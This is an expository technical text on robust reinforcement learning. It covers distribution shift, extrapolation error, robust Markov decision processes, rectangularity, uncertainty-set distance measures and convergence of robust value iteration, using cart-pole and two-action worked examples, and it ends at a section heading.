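# Robust reinforcement learning against worst-case dynamics, and distribution shift during fine-tuning

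## Background: policies, dynamics and two kinds of distribution shift

In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy, or rule for choosing actions, by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Robust reinforcement learning prepares for environments somewhat different from the training environment by looking for a policy that performs well in the worst environment of a specified set. The set usually consists of the training environment and everything sufficiently close to it. For example, an engineer who trains a walking robot in a simulator may want a guarantee that also covers floors more slippery than the simulated one.

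The main difficulty is that the guarantee must cover a policy and an environment different from those that produced the data. Fine-tuning, which continues training from a policy learned earlier, raises a related difficulty. As the policy changes, it moves away from the data used to train its estimates of each action's value.

### The decision process

Researchers usually model such problems as a Markov decision process. One example is a cart on a short track, with a pole hinged on top that falls over unless the cart keeps moving under it. The *state* consists of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed. The *actions* are pushes to the left or right, gentle or hard. The *reward* is 1 for every time step with the pole upright and 0 otherwise. The *dynamics*, also called the transition kernel and written P, are the probabilities of each next state given the current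 state and action. They depend on physical properties such as friction and the pole's weight. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the cart got there. A *policy* π assigns a probability to each action in each state.

The goal is to maximise the expected *return*, the sum of all future rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, call 1/(1 − γ) the effective horizon because it sets the time scale over which future rewards matter. With γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps, and the highest possible return on the cart is also 100.

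Two functions describe how good a policy is. The value function V^π(s) is the expected return from state s under π. The Q-function Q^π(s, a) is the expected return when the first action is a and π chooses all later ones; a learned estimate of it often goes by the name of *critic*. The Q-function satisfies the Bellman equation,

Q^π(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) π(a′ | s′) Q^π(s′, a′),

where the sum runs over all next states s′ and next actions a′. In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of whatever comes next. Replacing the average over a′ with a maximum gives the equation for the best possible policy. (The robust version also replaces the average over s′ with the least favourable average that the uncertainty set allows.)

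The equation also gives a way to compute Q. We start with any guess for Q, put it into the right-hand side, take the result as the new guess, and repeat. Each round multiplies the largest error in the table by at most γ, so the guesses converge to the only solution. This works when P is known and there are few enough states to list, but neither condition holds for a real cart.

### Learning from samples

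Without P, the learner has to use recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. For each transition, it moves Q(s, a) towards the target r + γQ(s′, a′). The target includes another estimate, Q(s′, a′), which may also be wrong. Training estimates on other estimates is called *bootstrapping*. The textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* explains its advantage, which is that the learner doesn't have to wait for the final outcome. For example, it can learn from a wobble before the pole falls.

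The cart's states form a continuum, so no table can hold them all. Instead, a neural network computes Q, and adjusting it for one state also changes its estimates for similar states. This is called *function approximation*. It lets learning generalise, but it also assigns values to states and actions for which there is no evidence.

In *on-policy* learning, the policy being improved collects its own data. *Off-policy* learning uses data from a different policy, the *behaviour policy*, which may be an earlier version of the current one. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) reserves the term *offline* for the stricter case in which the learner receives a fixed dataset and cannot interact with the environment until training is over. Its example is learning from hospital records, because clinicians would not let a partly trained policy treat patients to collect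 data.

Offline-to-online fine-tuning relaxes this restriction. The learner first trains on the fixed dataset, then continues training with experience it collects itself. It can now try actions the dataset lacked and observe the returns that follow, though performance often falls when online training begins.

Bootstrapping, function approximation and off-policy data are each useful, but combining them can make value estimates grow without bound. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto named this combination the deadly triad, which gives *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018) its title. This growth can happen because an off-policy learner may too rarely update the estimates used in its targets, while function approximation keeps changing them as a side effect of updates to other estimates.

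### Two ways for the data to be wrong

Suppose a cautious operator has recorded many hours of balancing, with gentle pushes and the cart near the middle of the track. A learner trained on these records arrives at a bolder policy that pushes hard and uses the whole track. In this *policy-induced shift*, the physics stays the same, but the cart now visits positions that are rare in the records. *Dynamics shift* occurs when the physics changes instead, for example when the operator's own policy runs on a cart with a heavier pole. The policy still chooses actions by the same rule, but the same push in the same state leads to a different next state.

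Policy-induced shift does harm even when the learner's data marks the correct action for every state. Levine and colleagues recount a theorem about imitation learning in this setting. If the learner errs with probability ε on states like those in its data, the best general bound on its expected mistakes over H steps grows as H²ε. If the marked states come from the learner's own policy, the bound grows only as Hε. For 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, the bounds are 10 mistakes and 0.1 mistakes, ignoring constants. The first bound is larger because a single mistake can take the learner into unfamiliar states, where the error rate ε no longer applies and the learner may keep erring until the trial ends.

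Dynamics shift is familiar in robotics as the gap between simulation and reality. Blanchet, Lu and colleagues point out in *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that a robust learner with a fixed dataset faces both shifts, while ordinary offline learning does not involve dynamics shift. Fine-tuning can also involve both, if the dataset comes from a simulator and the new experience from a real machine. *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (2026) shows that the size of the environment shift and the coverage of the data then jointly determine when the old data are still informative. *Coverage* means how often the data contain the states and actions that occur under the target policy in the relevant environments.

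### The three distributions

A policy and a set of dynamics together determine how often each state and action occur. Write d(s, a; π, P) for this frequency, with a visit at step t weighted by γ^t and the whole scaled so that it sums to one. The expected return is then

J(π, P) = (1/(1 − γ)) Σ d(s, a; π, P) r(s, a).

With known rewards, the policy and the dynamics therefore affect J only through d. Let β be the behaviour policy and P the dynamics of the *nominal environment*, where the data were collected. The *uncertainty set* is the set of dynamics around P against which the policy must be robust, and the *radius* is the size of that set. The *robust value* of π is the lowest J(π, W) for any dynamics W in the set. Three distributions matter, and the learner has samples from only the first.

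To illustrate the distances with invented numbers, suppose a hard push from the middle carries the cart into the end zone 10% of the time on the nominal track and 50% of the time on the iciest track in the uncertainty set. Gentle pushes never carry it there. The cautious operator pushes hard 1% of the time, and the learned policy always pushes hard.

| Distribution | Policy | Dynamics | Pushes that end in the end zone |
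|---|---|---|---|
| d(β, P) | behaviour | nominal | 1 in 1,000 |
| d(π, P) | learned | nominal | 1 in 10 |
| d(π, W) | learned | worst case | 1 in 2 |

Ordinary off-policy learning has to use data from the first row to learn about the second. Ten thousand recorded pushes contain about ten visits to the end zone, which is little evidence about a policy that will go there on a tenth of its pushes. Robust learning has to use the same ten visits to learn about the third row, where half of all pushes reach the end zone. If hard pushes never reached the end zone on the nominal track, an extreme case called *support shift*, no amount of nominal data would show what happens there.

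If the learner knows both policies, it can in principle correct for the first gap by giving more weight to recorded actions that π favours. Levine and colleagues warn that these weights multiply over many steps and the variance of the result can grow exponentially, but the learner can still compute them. To correct for the second gap, the learner would need to know W, which depends on the policy. Ice is the worst case for a policy that pushes hard, but a sticky track might be the worst case for a gentle one, so each change to π can change the worst-case environment. Letting the policy collect its own data therefore closes the first gap but not the second.

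### Extrapolation error

Missing data causes errors through the bootstrapped target, r + γQ(s′, a′). The learned policy chooses the next action a′, which may never have been taken in state s′ in the data. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call the resulting error *extrapolation error*. They give three causes: the data may not include the state-action pair; they may contain too few transitions to estimate the dynamics well; and training may give most weight to actions that the learned policy seldom takes.

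For problems small enough to write in a table, the error has an exact form. Let P̂ be the transition frequencies in the data and Q̂ the Q-function that follows from them. The error e = Q − Q̂ satisfies

e(s, a) = Σ [P(s′ | s, a) − P̂(s′ | s, a)] · [r + γQ̂(s′)] + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) e(s′),

where Q̂(s′) and e(s′) are averages over the actions that π takes in s′. The first term is the local mistake about the dynamics, and it matters most where the stakes are high. The second is the error inherited from the states that follow. An accurate record of one action is thus no protection if it leads to a state where the policy does something unrecorded.

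Even if errors of this kind average zero, a policy that picks the action with the highest estimate favours overestimates. Suppose that ten actions are equally good and that each estimate is off by +1 or −1 with equal chance. The highest estimate is too high by 1 unless all ten are too low, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. The policy therefore almost always picks an overestimate, which then enters the target for the preceding state. If every target adds a new overestimate of 1, then with γ = 0.99 the total builds up to 99, nearly the whole range of possible returns on the cart.

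A learner that collects its own data can correct an overestimate by trying the action, getting less reward than expected, and lowering its estimate. A learner with a fixed dataset can't try the action, so the overestimate can persist. Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated this on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, by training two agents with the same algorithm on the same data for a million steps. One agent collected the data and the other only learned from them. The second did much worse in every trial. An agent trained only on an expert's data also failed, because it soon began choosing non-expert actions whose values it overestimated. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) similarly found that the algorithms it tested on Atari games performed worse than the policy that had supplied the data.

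More data of the same kind may not help. In an experiment that Levine and colleagues reproduce, a simulated running robot's returns rose and then fell sharply during offline training, and larger datasets did not generally prevent the fall. Reweighting the data does not help either because, as *Frictional Q-Learning* (2025) notes, no weight can restore a state-action pair that is missing from the data.

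*Conservative methods* are the usual response. Some keep the learned policy close to the behaviour policy, so that targets seldom involve unfamiliar actions. Others lower the value estimates of actions that the data support poorly, so that maximisation no longer selects them. Both have drawbacks. Levine and colleagues give the example of data from a policy that acts entirely at random. The data cover every action well, but requiring the new policy to resemble the old one would force it to stay nearly random. A milder rule that only forbids actions outside the data avoids this. According to *Adaptive Replay Buffer for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the constraints that stabilise offline training can also inhibit the exploration that online fine-tuning is meant to allow.

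This caution differs from robustness. A conservative method guards against ignorance of the nominal environment, so enough data of the right kind removes the need for it. Even with that data, a robust method is still needed to guard against the environment being different from the nominal one. *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity* (2022) explains that the standard penalty for scarce data no longer applies in the robust setting, because the robust value depends on the nominal dynamics in a highly nonlinear way.

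### Proofs, simulations and physical trials

A proof covers every environment that meets its assumptions, and only a proof can cover an infinite uncertainty set completely. Proofs can also show that no algorithm could succeed with less data. But the assumptions are demanding. Chen and colleagues write that sharp and complete results exist only in relatively basic settings, and their monograph deals mostly with finite tables of states and actions. Many theorems also assume a generative model, an idealised simulator that returns a random next state for any chosen state and action. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, defend it as a way to find fundamental limits and design principles. However, it assumes away the problem of data coverage, so a guarantee proved with it needs further argument before it applies to a fixed dataset.

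In simulation, the experimenter can use neural networks, set the pole's weight exactly, and compare the critic's estimates with the actual returns. A poor return under one permitted setting proves that the robust value is at least that low, apart from sampling error, but even if returns are good under twenty settings, an untested one may be worse.

Physical trials include effects that the simulator left out. *FORCE* (2026) measures success rates and execution steps on a single Franka robot arm with two cameras, before and after online fine-tuning, so any gain occurs under real friction and delays. But nobody knows the arm's true dynamics or can test it across a whole uncertainty set, so such a trial measures performance in one environment and leaves the robust value unknown. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) cites evidence of benefits from offline-to-online learning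 in industrial deployments, but finds little systematic understanding of how it performs when the environment changes.

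## Theorems on planning for the worst case: the robust Markov decision process

Suppose the planner knows the nominal dynamics exactly and an engineer has fixed the uncertainty set. The planner then needs no data, and the only remaining difficulty is computation. Whether a computer can find the best robust policy in reasonable time depends mostly on the shape of the uncertainty set.

### Origins and objective

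No model fits a real machine exactly, so engineers in robust control design one controller to work for every machine within some margin of the model. Satia and Lave brought a similar idea to Markov decision processes in 1973, in what *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) identifies as the first paper on the subject. They noted the likeness to stochastic games, which Shapley introduced in 1953 and in which the moves of two players together determine the next state. The subject took its present form in 2005, when Iyengar, and independently Nilim and El Ghaoui, proved that step-by-step planning still works if the uncertainty separates across states and actions. In 2013 Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem extended the theory to uncertainty that separates only across states.

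With U for the uncertainty set and J(π, W), as before, for the expected return, the objective is

max over π of [ min over W in U of J(π, W) ].

The inner minimum is the robust value of π. Researchers often describe the minimization as an imaginary adversary who sees the policy and then picks the dynamics under which it performs worst.

### Rectangularity

The harm this adversary can do depends on how freely it can choose the dynamics. Suppose a cart must cross a track, and its policy pushes hard in the first half and gently in the second. Ice halves the cart's chance of getting through the first half but does no harm in the second, and a sticky floor does the opposite. If the adversary must choose one floor for the whole track, the cart gets across half the time with either choice. If the adversary can ice the first half and make the second half sticky, the chance falls to a quarter.

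*Rectangularity* gives the adversary this second kind of freedom. An uncertainty set is *sa-rectangular* if the adversary can choose the next-state distribution for each state and action independently, from its own set U(s, a). It is *s-rectangular* if the choices are independent across states but may be linked across the actions within a state. The name comes from geometry, where a rectangle contains every combination of a permitted horizontal coordinate and a permitted vertical coordinate.

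The rectangularity assumption is often physically wrong, since friction and mass usually affect many states at once. It is mathematically attractive because it lets the adversary choose the dynamics separately for each state, just as the planner does with actions.

### The robust Bellman equation

Fix a policy π and look at the problem from the adversary's side. The states are the same as before. The adversary's "actions" are the permitted next-state distributions, and its reward is the planner's reward with the sign reversed. This is an ordinary decision process, so it has an ordinary Bellman equation, in which the adversary makes the best choice in each state separately. For an sa-rectangular set, the planner's robust Q-function therefore satisfies

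Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ min over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′) V(s′),

where V(s′) is the average of Q(s′, a′) over the actions that π takes in s′. Letting the planner choose its best action gives the equation for the optimal robust policy:

V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ min over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′) V(s′) }.

The planner can solve it by repeated substitution, as in the ordinary case. If two guesses V₁ and V₂ differ by at most δ in every state, their averages under any distribution p also differ by at most δ, and so do the minima of those averages over p. Discounting shrinks the difference to at most γδ, and taking the maximum over actions cannot enlarge it. The update is therefore a *contraction*, meaning that each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, the same factor as in the ordinary case. With γ = 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1, and an initial guess of zero everywhere, Grand-Clément's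 bound guarantees an error below 0.1 within 691 rounds. Each round takes more computation than in ordinary planning because the planner must also solve the inner minimisation for every state and action.

The two kinds of rectangularity lead to different optimal policies. Under sa-rectangularity, the adversary can in effect respond to the planner's action, so some deterministic policy is optimal. Under s-rectangularity, the adversary must choose the dynamics for all the actions in a state together, and the planner can sometimes hedge by randomising. Grand-Clément gives an example with two states and two actions in which the only optimal *stationary* policy, meaning one that depends only on the current state, takes one action with probability √3 − 1, or about 0.73. If an s-rectangular set is closed and convex (it contains every average of its members), some stationary policy is optimal. The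 robust value for such a set is also the same whether the planner or the adversary commits first.

### What goes wrong without rectangularity

For general sets, even finding the robust value of one fixed policy is NP-hard. No known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases, and most computer scientists believe none can. Grand-Clément proves this with an argument adapted from Joel Goh and coauthors. The argument uses a map of n towns and a traveller who makes no decisions, earning 1 at each visit to the home town and nothing elsewhere. The adversary sets the probability of taking each road. The probabilities on the roads out of each town must sum to one, as always, but the probabilities on the roads into it must also sum to one. This second condition links the adversary's choices at different towns, which breaks rectangularity.

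Under these rules the traveller gets home within n steps on average, so the discounted return is at least 1/(1 − γⁿ). The return equals this bound only if the traveller comes home after exactly n steps every time, which is possible only if some round trip visits every town once. Computing the worst-case return would therefore determine whether such a round trip exists, which is an NP-hard problem. The problem is this hard even though the set of candidate dynamics in the proof is convex with flat sides. Optimising the policy can be NP-hard even when the set contains only two candidate dynamics.

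The contraction argument does not depend on rectangularity, so the iteration still converges for these sets, but generally to the wrong value. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* that any method based on the robust Bellman equation in effect solves the problem for a larger set, the smallest convex s-rectangular set containing the original. In the cart example, an engineer who lists an icy track and a sticky track and then runs the standard algorithm gets the answer for a track with both. That answer, a quarter, is still a valid lower bound on performance, but the correct value is a half.

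Grand-Clément shows that the robust Bellman equation gives the correct optimum for all rewards, starting distributions and discount factors only if the uncertainty set is s-rectangular after all weighted averages of its members are added. For a narrower class of rewards, some other sets are also tractable.

### Three ways to measure distance

Most uncertainty sets contain every distribution p whose distance from the nominal distribution P(· | s, a) is at most ρ, the radius. The choice of distance measure determines which model errors the policy is robust to.

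*Total variation* is half the sum of |p(s′) − P(s′)| over all next states, which equals the amount of probability that must move to turn P into p. With radius 0.2, the adversary may move 20% of the total probability from the best outcomes to the worst state in the state space.

*Kullback-Leibler divergence* is Σ p(s′) log(p(s′)/P(s′)). It is infinite if p gives positive probability to a state that has zero probability under P, so the adversary can make unlikely outcomes more likely but cannot introduce impossible ones.

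*Wasserstein distance* also accounts for how far the probability moves. In its simplest form, it is the smallest possible sum of probability moved times distance moved when turning P into p. If a cart ends up a centimetre from its predicted position, the error is small under Wasserstein distance, even if the model gave that exact position no probability. Under total variation, the error could be as large as if the cart had left the track.

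### A price instead of a limit

The inner minimum ranges over whole distributions, which looks expensive when there are many states. A standard device reduces it to a search over a single number. Instead of limiting the adversary to a radius, charge it a price λ for every unit of distance D(p, P):

min over all p of { Σ p(s′) V(s′) + λ D(p, P) }.

This penalised minimum has a simple form for two of the distances. E denotes the average under the nominal distribution P, and V_min denotes the value of the worst state.

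- For total variation it is E[ min(V, V_min + λ) ]. Moving probability from a state to the worst one is worth the price only if the difference in value exceeds λ, so the penalty amounts to capping all values at V_min + λ.
- For Kullback-Leibler divergence it is −λ log E[ exp(−V/λ) ]. The adversary multiplies the probability of each state by exp(−V/λ) and rescales, which favours bad states smoothly.

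To return to the original problem with its fixed radius, subtract λρ and take the best price:

min over p within radius ρ of Σ p(s′) V(s′) = max over λ ≥ 0 of { penalised minimum − λρ }.

Any distribution within the radius has a penalty of at most λρ, so subtracting λρ from the penalised minimum gives at most that distribution's average without the penalty. This lower bound equals the worst-case average at the best λ because the distance is convex. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) proves an equivalent formula for total variation that allows the worst case to reach nominally impossible states. These *dual formulas* are also useful for learning because, apart from V_min, they contain only averages under the nominal dynamics, which can be estimated from samples of the nominal environment.

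Wasserstein sets also have a dual with one multiplier. Hafsi, Mekkaoui and colleagues (2026) use it to compute each one-step worst case in *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity*. They point out that the worst-case dynamics usually have no closed form and change whenever the policy does. This makes it hard to improve a policy by following the gradient of its robust value.

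Some researchers keep the penalty coefficient λ and drop the radius. In this *regularised* version, the penalised minimum replaces the minimum over U(s, a) in the Bellman equation, with the same λ for every state and action. The same contraction argument applies, and for Kullback-Leibler divergence the planner no longer has to solve an inner minimisation. However, λ is harder to interpret than a radius, because a fixed λ corresponds to a different radius in each state. The adversary distorts the dynamics more where the return depends more on the next state.

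Regularisation can also mean a penalty on the planner's policy, for example for being too close to deterministic. Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson (2024), in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems*, cite results by Derman and colleagues and by Eysenbach and Levine showing that a policy trained with such a penalty in one environment is also robust to a set of environments around that one.

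### A choice between two actions

Suppose action A leads to a state worth 12 with probability 0.75 and otherwise to a state worth 0, while action B always leads to a state worth 8.5. Under these nominal probabilities, A is better, with an average of 9 against 8.5.

With a total-variation radius of 0.2, the adversary moves 0.2 of A's probability from 12 to 0, which leaves 0.55 × 12 = 6.6. For B, it moves 0.2 from 8.5 to the state worth 0, which leaves 0.8 × 8.5 = 6.8, so B is now better. The dual formula gives the same values. The best λ for A is 12, which gives 9 − 12 × 0.2 = 6.6, and the best λ for B is 8.5, which gives 8.5 − 8.5 × 0.2 = 6.8.

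In the nominal environment, B never leads to the state worth 0. If the worst case may use only outcomes that are nominally possible, the adversary cannot lower B's value, which stays at 8.5, while A's still falls to 6.6. The restriction also lowers the radius at which the planner should switch from A to B, from 1/7 (about 0.14) to 1/24 (about 0.04).

A Kullback-Leibler set imposes this restriction automatically. A radius of 0.094 is just enough to lower A's chance of success from 0.75 to 0.55. The optimal dual multiplier is then about 13.4, and the dual formula gives 7.86 − 1.26 = 6.6. For a Wasserstein set, let the distance between two states be the difference in their values. Lowering an average value by 1 then always uses exactly 1 unit of the radius, so with radius 1 both actions lose the same amount and A is still the better action.

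| Uncertainty set | Value of A | Value of B | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 8.5 | A |
| Total variation, radius 0.2 | 6.6 | 6.8 | B |
| The same, nominally possible outcomes only | 6.6 | 8.5 | B |
| Kullback-Leibler, radius 0.094 | 6.6 | 8.5 | B |
| Wasserstein, radius 1 | 8 | 7.5 | A |

No theorem can settle which row is right. An engineer who believes that B's certain outcome could fail in deployment needs a set that includes the failure. The distinction is easy to miss in the literature because both versions can go by the same name. According to Lu and colleagues, earlier work on how much data robust learning needs under total variation used a definition that implicitly excluded outcomes impossible under the nominal model. Support shift makes the distinction critical when the learner has to collect its own data.

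### Random dynamics and the word "distributionally"

Many papers call their problem *distributionally robust*. Often this only means that the set is a neighbourhood of a nominal distribution, as above. In a stricter sense, it means that the dynamics are random and the adversary chooses the distribution they are drawn from. Under the usual assumptions, this stricter version is equivalent to the ordinary robust problem.

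Suppose nature draws new dynamics at every step, the planner does not see the draw, and the adversary's choices are independent across states. Grand-Clément proves that the return then depends only on the average dynamics at each step. Similarly, a coin drawn at random from a bag of biased coins and tossed once lands heads with the average probability of the coins in the bag. A robust process whose uncertainty set consists of these average dynamics therefore has the same solution as the original problem.

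The equivalence fails if nature draws the dynamics once and keeps them. A planner can then learn about the dynamics from the transitions it observes, just as repeated tosses of a coin give information about its bias. The resulting problem is also much harder, since even maximising the average return over two known candidate dynamics is NP-hard.

### Are robust policies too cautious?

Zouitine and colleagues describe the policies from robust planning as very conservative by design, particularly when the uncertainty set is large and rectangular. For example, consider a 20-step task that never fails under the nominal dynamics, with a total-variation radius of only 0.05. If there is a terminal state that gives no further reward, the adversary can send the process there with probability 0.05 at every step. The chance of avoiding that state for all 20 steps is then 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

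If each step, including the first, gives a reward of 1, the expected total falls from 20 to 12.8. More generally, Lu and colleagues show that over H steps the robust values of the best and worst states can differ by at most (1 − (1 − ρ)^H)/ρ, which is also 12.8 here. In a deterministic task with such an end state, the radius works like an additional discount factor of 1 − ρ. Combined with γ = 0.99, a radius of 0.05 shortens the effective horizon from 100 steps to about 17. A planner with this horizon may decline to give up reward now for a larger reward 50 steps later, even when doing so would be worthwhile in the nominal environment.

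The 36% figure is correct if the task really might end with probability 0.05 at each step. But an engineer who picked 0.05 to mean "the model is about 5% off" probably did not mean to plan for a 64% chance of failure.

One response is to shrink the set's radius. At 0.005, the chance of survival in the same task is 90%. If the procedure that builds the set captures the true dynamics with probability 95%, the robust policy achieves at least its computed value with at least that probability. A smaller set gives a higher computed value but is less likely to contain the true dynamics, which weakens the guarantee. Zouitine and colleagues cite 2013 work by Lim and colleagues that avoids part of this trade-off by learning about the set during operation and tightening it.

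The uncertainty set can also change shape while staying rectangular. Li and colleagues build the set from mixtures of a few complete models, such as models of a warehouse under low, normal and peak demand. The adversary can choose a different mixture in each state, but it cannot make the stock vanish unless one of the models already allows it. This removes the most absurd scenarios and keeps the Bellman equation valid, but the adversary can still combine low demand in one state with peak demand in the next.

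**Non-rectangular sets.** To rule out such combinations, the engineer has to use a set that links the dynamics in different states. One such family, called "lightning does not strike twice", limits how often the dynamics may deviate from the nominal ones. If only one of the 20 steps can go wrong, the chance of survival is 95% at the original radius of 0.05. Grand-Clément lists this family among the non-rectangular sets that remain tractable under additional assumptions. The hardness result still applies to non-rectangular sets in general, so finding a less cautious policy can take a great deal of computation.

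**Fixed and changing dynamics.** For a stationary policy and a rectangular set, an adversary that can change the dynamics at every step does no more harm than one that has to fix them at the start. In the 20-step task, for instance, the worst adversary does the same thing at every step. Real friction usually stays the same during a task, but guarding against changing dynamics as well doesn't lower the guaranteed return.

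The distinction matters when the planner can learn during the task. In an example from Grand-Clément, one of two actions leads to a state with reward 1 and the other to a state with reward 0, but the planner does not know which action is which. After either state, the process returns to the start. The best stationary policy chooses each action with probability 1/2 every time, for a return of 24.9 with γ = 0.99. A policy with memory chooses this way only the first time, observes the result, and takes the good action from then on, for a return of 49.3.

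Memory loses this advantage if the adversary can swap the two actions at every visit, which makes tossing a coin optimal again. The advantage also disappears if the set contains the mixture in which each action is rewarded half the time, because every policy earns 24.9 under that mixture. Finding the best policy against fixed dynamics is also NP-hard in general, so a planner cannot simply switch to this less cautious formulation.

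Zouitine and colleagues propose IWOCS (Incremental Worst-Case Search), which keeps to stationary policies but treats the problem as a series of ordinary Markov decision processes. It solves one environment, searches the set for the environment in which the resulting policy does worst, and solves that one too. It then gives each action the lowest of the values found so far and repeats the search with the policy that follows from these values.

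They tested IWOCS on a small grid with three corridors, in which wind blows the walker back with probability α, α³ or α⁶. There were 25 possible values of α between 0 and 0.5. IWOCS found the worst environment after two iterations and reached the same value as the robust Bellman iteration. This case is favourable because stronger wind hurts in every corridor, so a single α is worst everywhere. The values IWOCS computes never rise from one round to the next, so they always converge. But if the search misses the worst environment, they may converge above the true robust value, which would make the policy look safer than it is. That risk is greater in the deep-learning version, where the search must handle neural-network policies and continuous states.

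## Convergence proofs: why robust learning is always off-policy

In the tabular setting, each robust Bellman update multiplies the largest error by at most γ, however often each state appears in the data. According to *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026), this property is the main reason the usual convergence analysis also covers discounted robust learning.

When there are too many states for a table, the learner has to fit a function to the states in its data, so how often each state appears matters again. A learner that doesn't know the nominal dynamics gets only one sampled next state at a time, and estimating the worst case from a single sample generally gives a biased result.

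### Robust projected value iteration

Tamar, Xu and Mannor (2013), in *Scaling Up Robust MDPs by Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with the first complication. Their planner knows the uncertainty set but has too many states to list. It approximates the value of a state by a weighted sum of a few features, such as the cart's position and speed, and adjusts only the weights. To evaluate a fixed policy π, it repeats three steps:

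1. For each state s on a long recorded trajectory, compute the robust target r(s, π(s)) + γ min Σ p(s′)V(s′), where V is the current estimate and the minimum runs over the permitted next-state distributions p.
2. Choose the weights that fit these targets with the smallest mean squared error over the trajectory.
3. Use the fitted function as the new V.

The second step, a *projection*, replaces the targets with the nearest function that the features can express. The distance is the data-weighted error, the square root of Σ d(s)f(s)², where f(s) is the error in state s and d(s) is how often s appears in the data.

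Each round combines a robust update, which shrinks the largest error, with a projection, which never increases the data-weighted error. Because each step can increase the error that the other controls, a full round may increase both.

Ordinary learning avoids this problem when the data come from the policy under evaluation, because the ordinary Bellman update then shrinks the data-weighted error too. With off-policy data, this is no longer guaranteed, and Hallak (2015) notes in *Emphatic TD Bellman Operator is a Contraction* that standard methods may even diverge.

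### The discount-ratio assumption

Tamar and colleagues restore the protection with an assumption. Let P_e(s′ | s) be the probability of moving from s to s′ in the process that generated the data. There must be a number β below 1 (no longer the behaviour policy) such that

γ W(s′ | s, π(s)) ≤ β P_e(s′ | s)

for all dynamics W in the uncertainty set and all states s and s′.

To see why this suffices, take two guesses y and z, and suppose the robust update of y is the higher one in state s. Let W be the worst dynamics for z. W is also allowed for y, though it may not be the worst for y, so the two updates differ by at most γ Σ W(s′)|y(s′) − z(s′)|. By the assumption, this is at most β Σ P_e(s′ | s)|y(s′) − z(s′)|. Averaging over P_e cannot increase the data-weighted distance between the guesses, because d is the long-run distribution under P_e, and the projection cannot increase it either.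 Each round therefore multiplies this distance by at most β, and the iteration converges to a single answer. The bound on that answer's error grows as 1/(1 − β).

The assumption is very demanding. Suppose the data come from π in the nominal environment and γ = 0.99. Then no next state can become more than about 1% likelier in relative terms, since 1/0.99 is about 1.0101. If the cart slips with probability 0.01 in the data, the worst-case probability must stay below 0.0102. Less than 1% of the total probability can move, whereas the total-variation sets in the earlier examples moved 5% or 20%. An outcome that never occurs in the data must remain impossible, which rules out support shift. Letting the probability of slipping double would require a discount factor below 0.5, and so an effective horizon of less than two steps.

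### How the iteration diverges

An invented example with two states shows what can go wrong. A cart is either on dry track or on ice, and every step gives a reward of −1, so with γ = 0.99 the true value is −100 in both states whatever the dynamics. In the data, the cart is on ice at the next step with probability 0.01. The uncertainty set allows any probability from 0.01 to 0.1. The only feature is 1 on dry track and 2 on ice, so with weight w the estimated values are w and 2w.

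Once w is negative, the estimated value of ice is twice as negative as that of dry track, so the adversary sets the probability of ice to 0.1. The target in both states is then −1 + 0.99 × (0.9w + 0.1 × 2w), or −1 + 1.089w. Because the target is the same in both states, the best-fitting w is the target multiplied by 1.01/1.03, so each round replaces w with about −0.98 + 1.068w. Starting from zero, w falls below −10,000 within 100 rounds. If the probability of ice stays at 0.01, w converges to about −50, which is still a poor estimate because the feature is poor.

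The iteration diverges because ice makes up 1% of the data but 10% of the worst case. The fit gives little weight to the error on ice, but the next target depends heavily on that error. In this example the iteration remains stable up to a worst-case ice probability of about 0.03, so the assumption is stricter than necessary. Tamar and colleagues knew of no weaker version that would work for general features.

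The assumption fails in both states of this example, but Tamar and colleagues show that the iteration may diverge even if the assumption fails in only one state and the planner stores that state's value exactly instead of approximating it.

Transitions to a terminal state need not satisfy the inequality, because the value there is zero and the planner never estimates it. This helps in optimal stopping problems, where the only decision is when to quit. If the assumption holds for data from a policy that never quits, it holds for every other policy, since quitting only replaces ordinary transitions with terminal ones.

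Tamar and colleagues tested their method on pricing an option to sell an asset at a fixed price before a deadline. They built the uncertainty set from a confidence interval for the probability that the price rises. Averaged over 200 runs, the robust policy earned more than the ordinary one in the worst outcomes and less in the best.

The other exception is *averagers*, approximators that compute each state's value as a weighted average of values stored for other states. Averaging cannot increase the largest error, so the iteration converges without the assumption. The iteration in the ice example could not diverge with an averager, because no estimate could be twice as large as every stored value.

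### Why collecting new data does not help

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the simplest way to avoid off-policy data is to collect data with the current policy. In *Reinforcement Learning under Model Mismatch*, Roy, Xu and Pokutta (2017) point out that in the robust setting "all methods are necessarily off-policy", because a policy no longer has one fixed set of transition probabilities. The learner can sample from d(π, P), but the robust value depends on d(π, W). A robust learner with function approximation and bootstrapped targets therefore has all three elements of the deadly triad, even if it collects all its data with its current policy.

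When values are stored in a table, robust learning still converges on off-policy data, though more slowly, provided that every state-action pair keeps recurring.

### Robust Q-learning and temporal-difference learning

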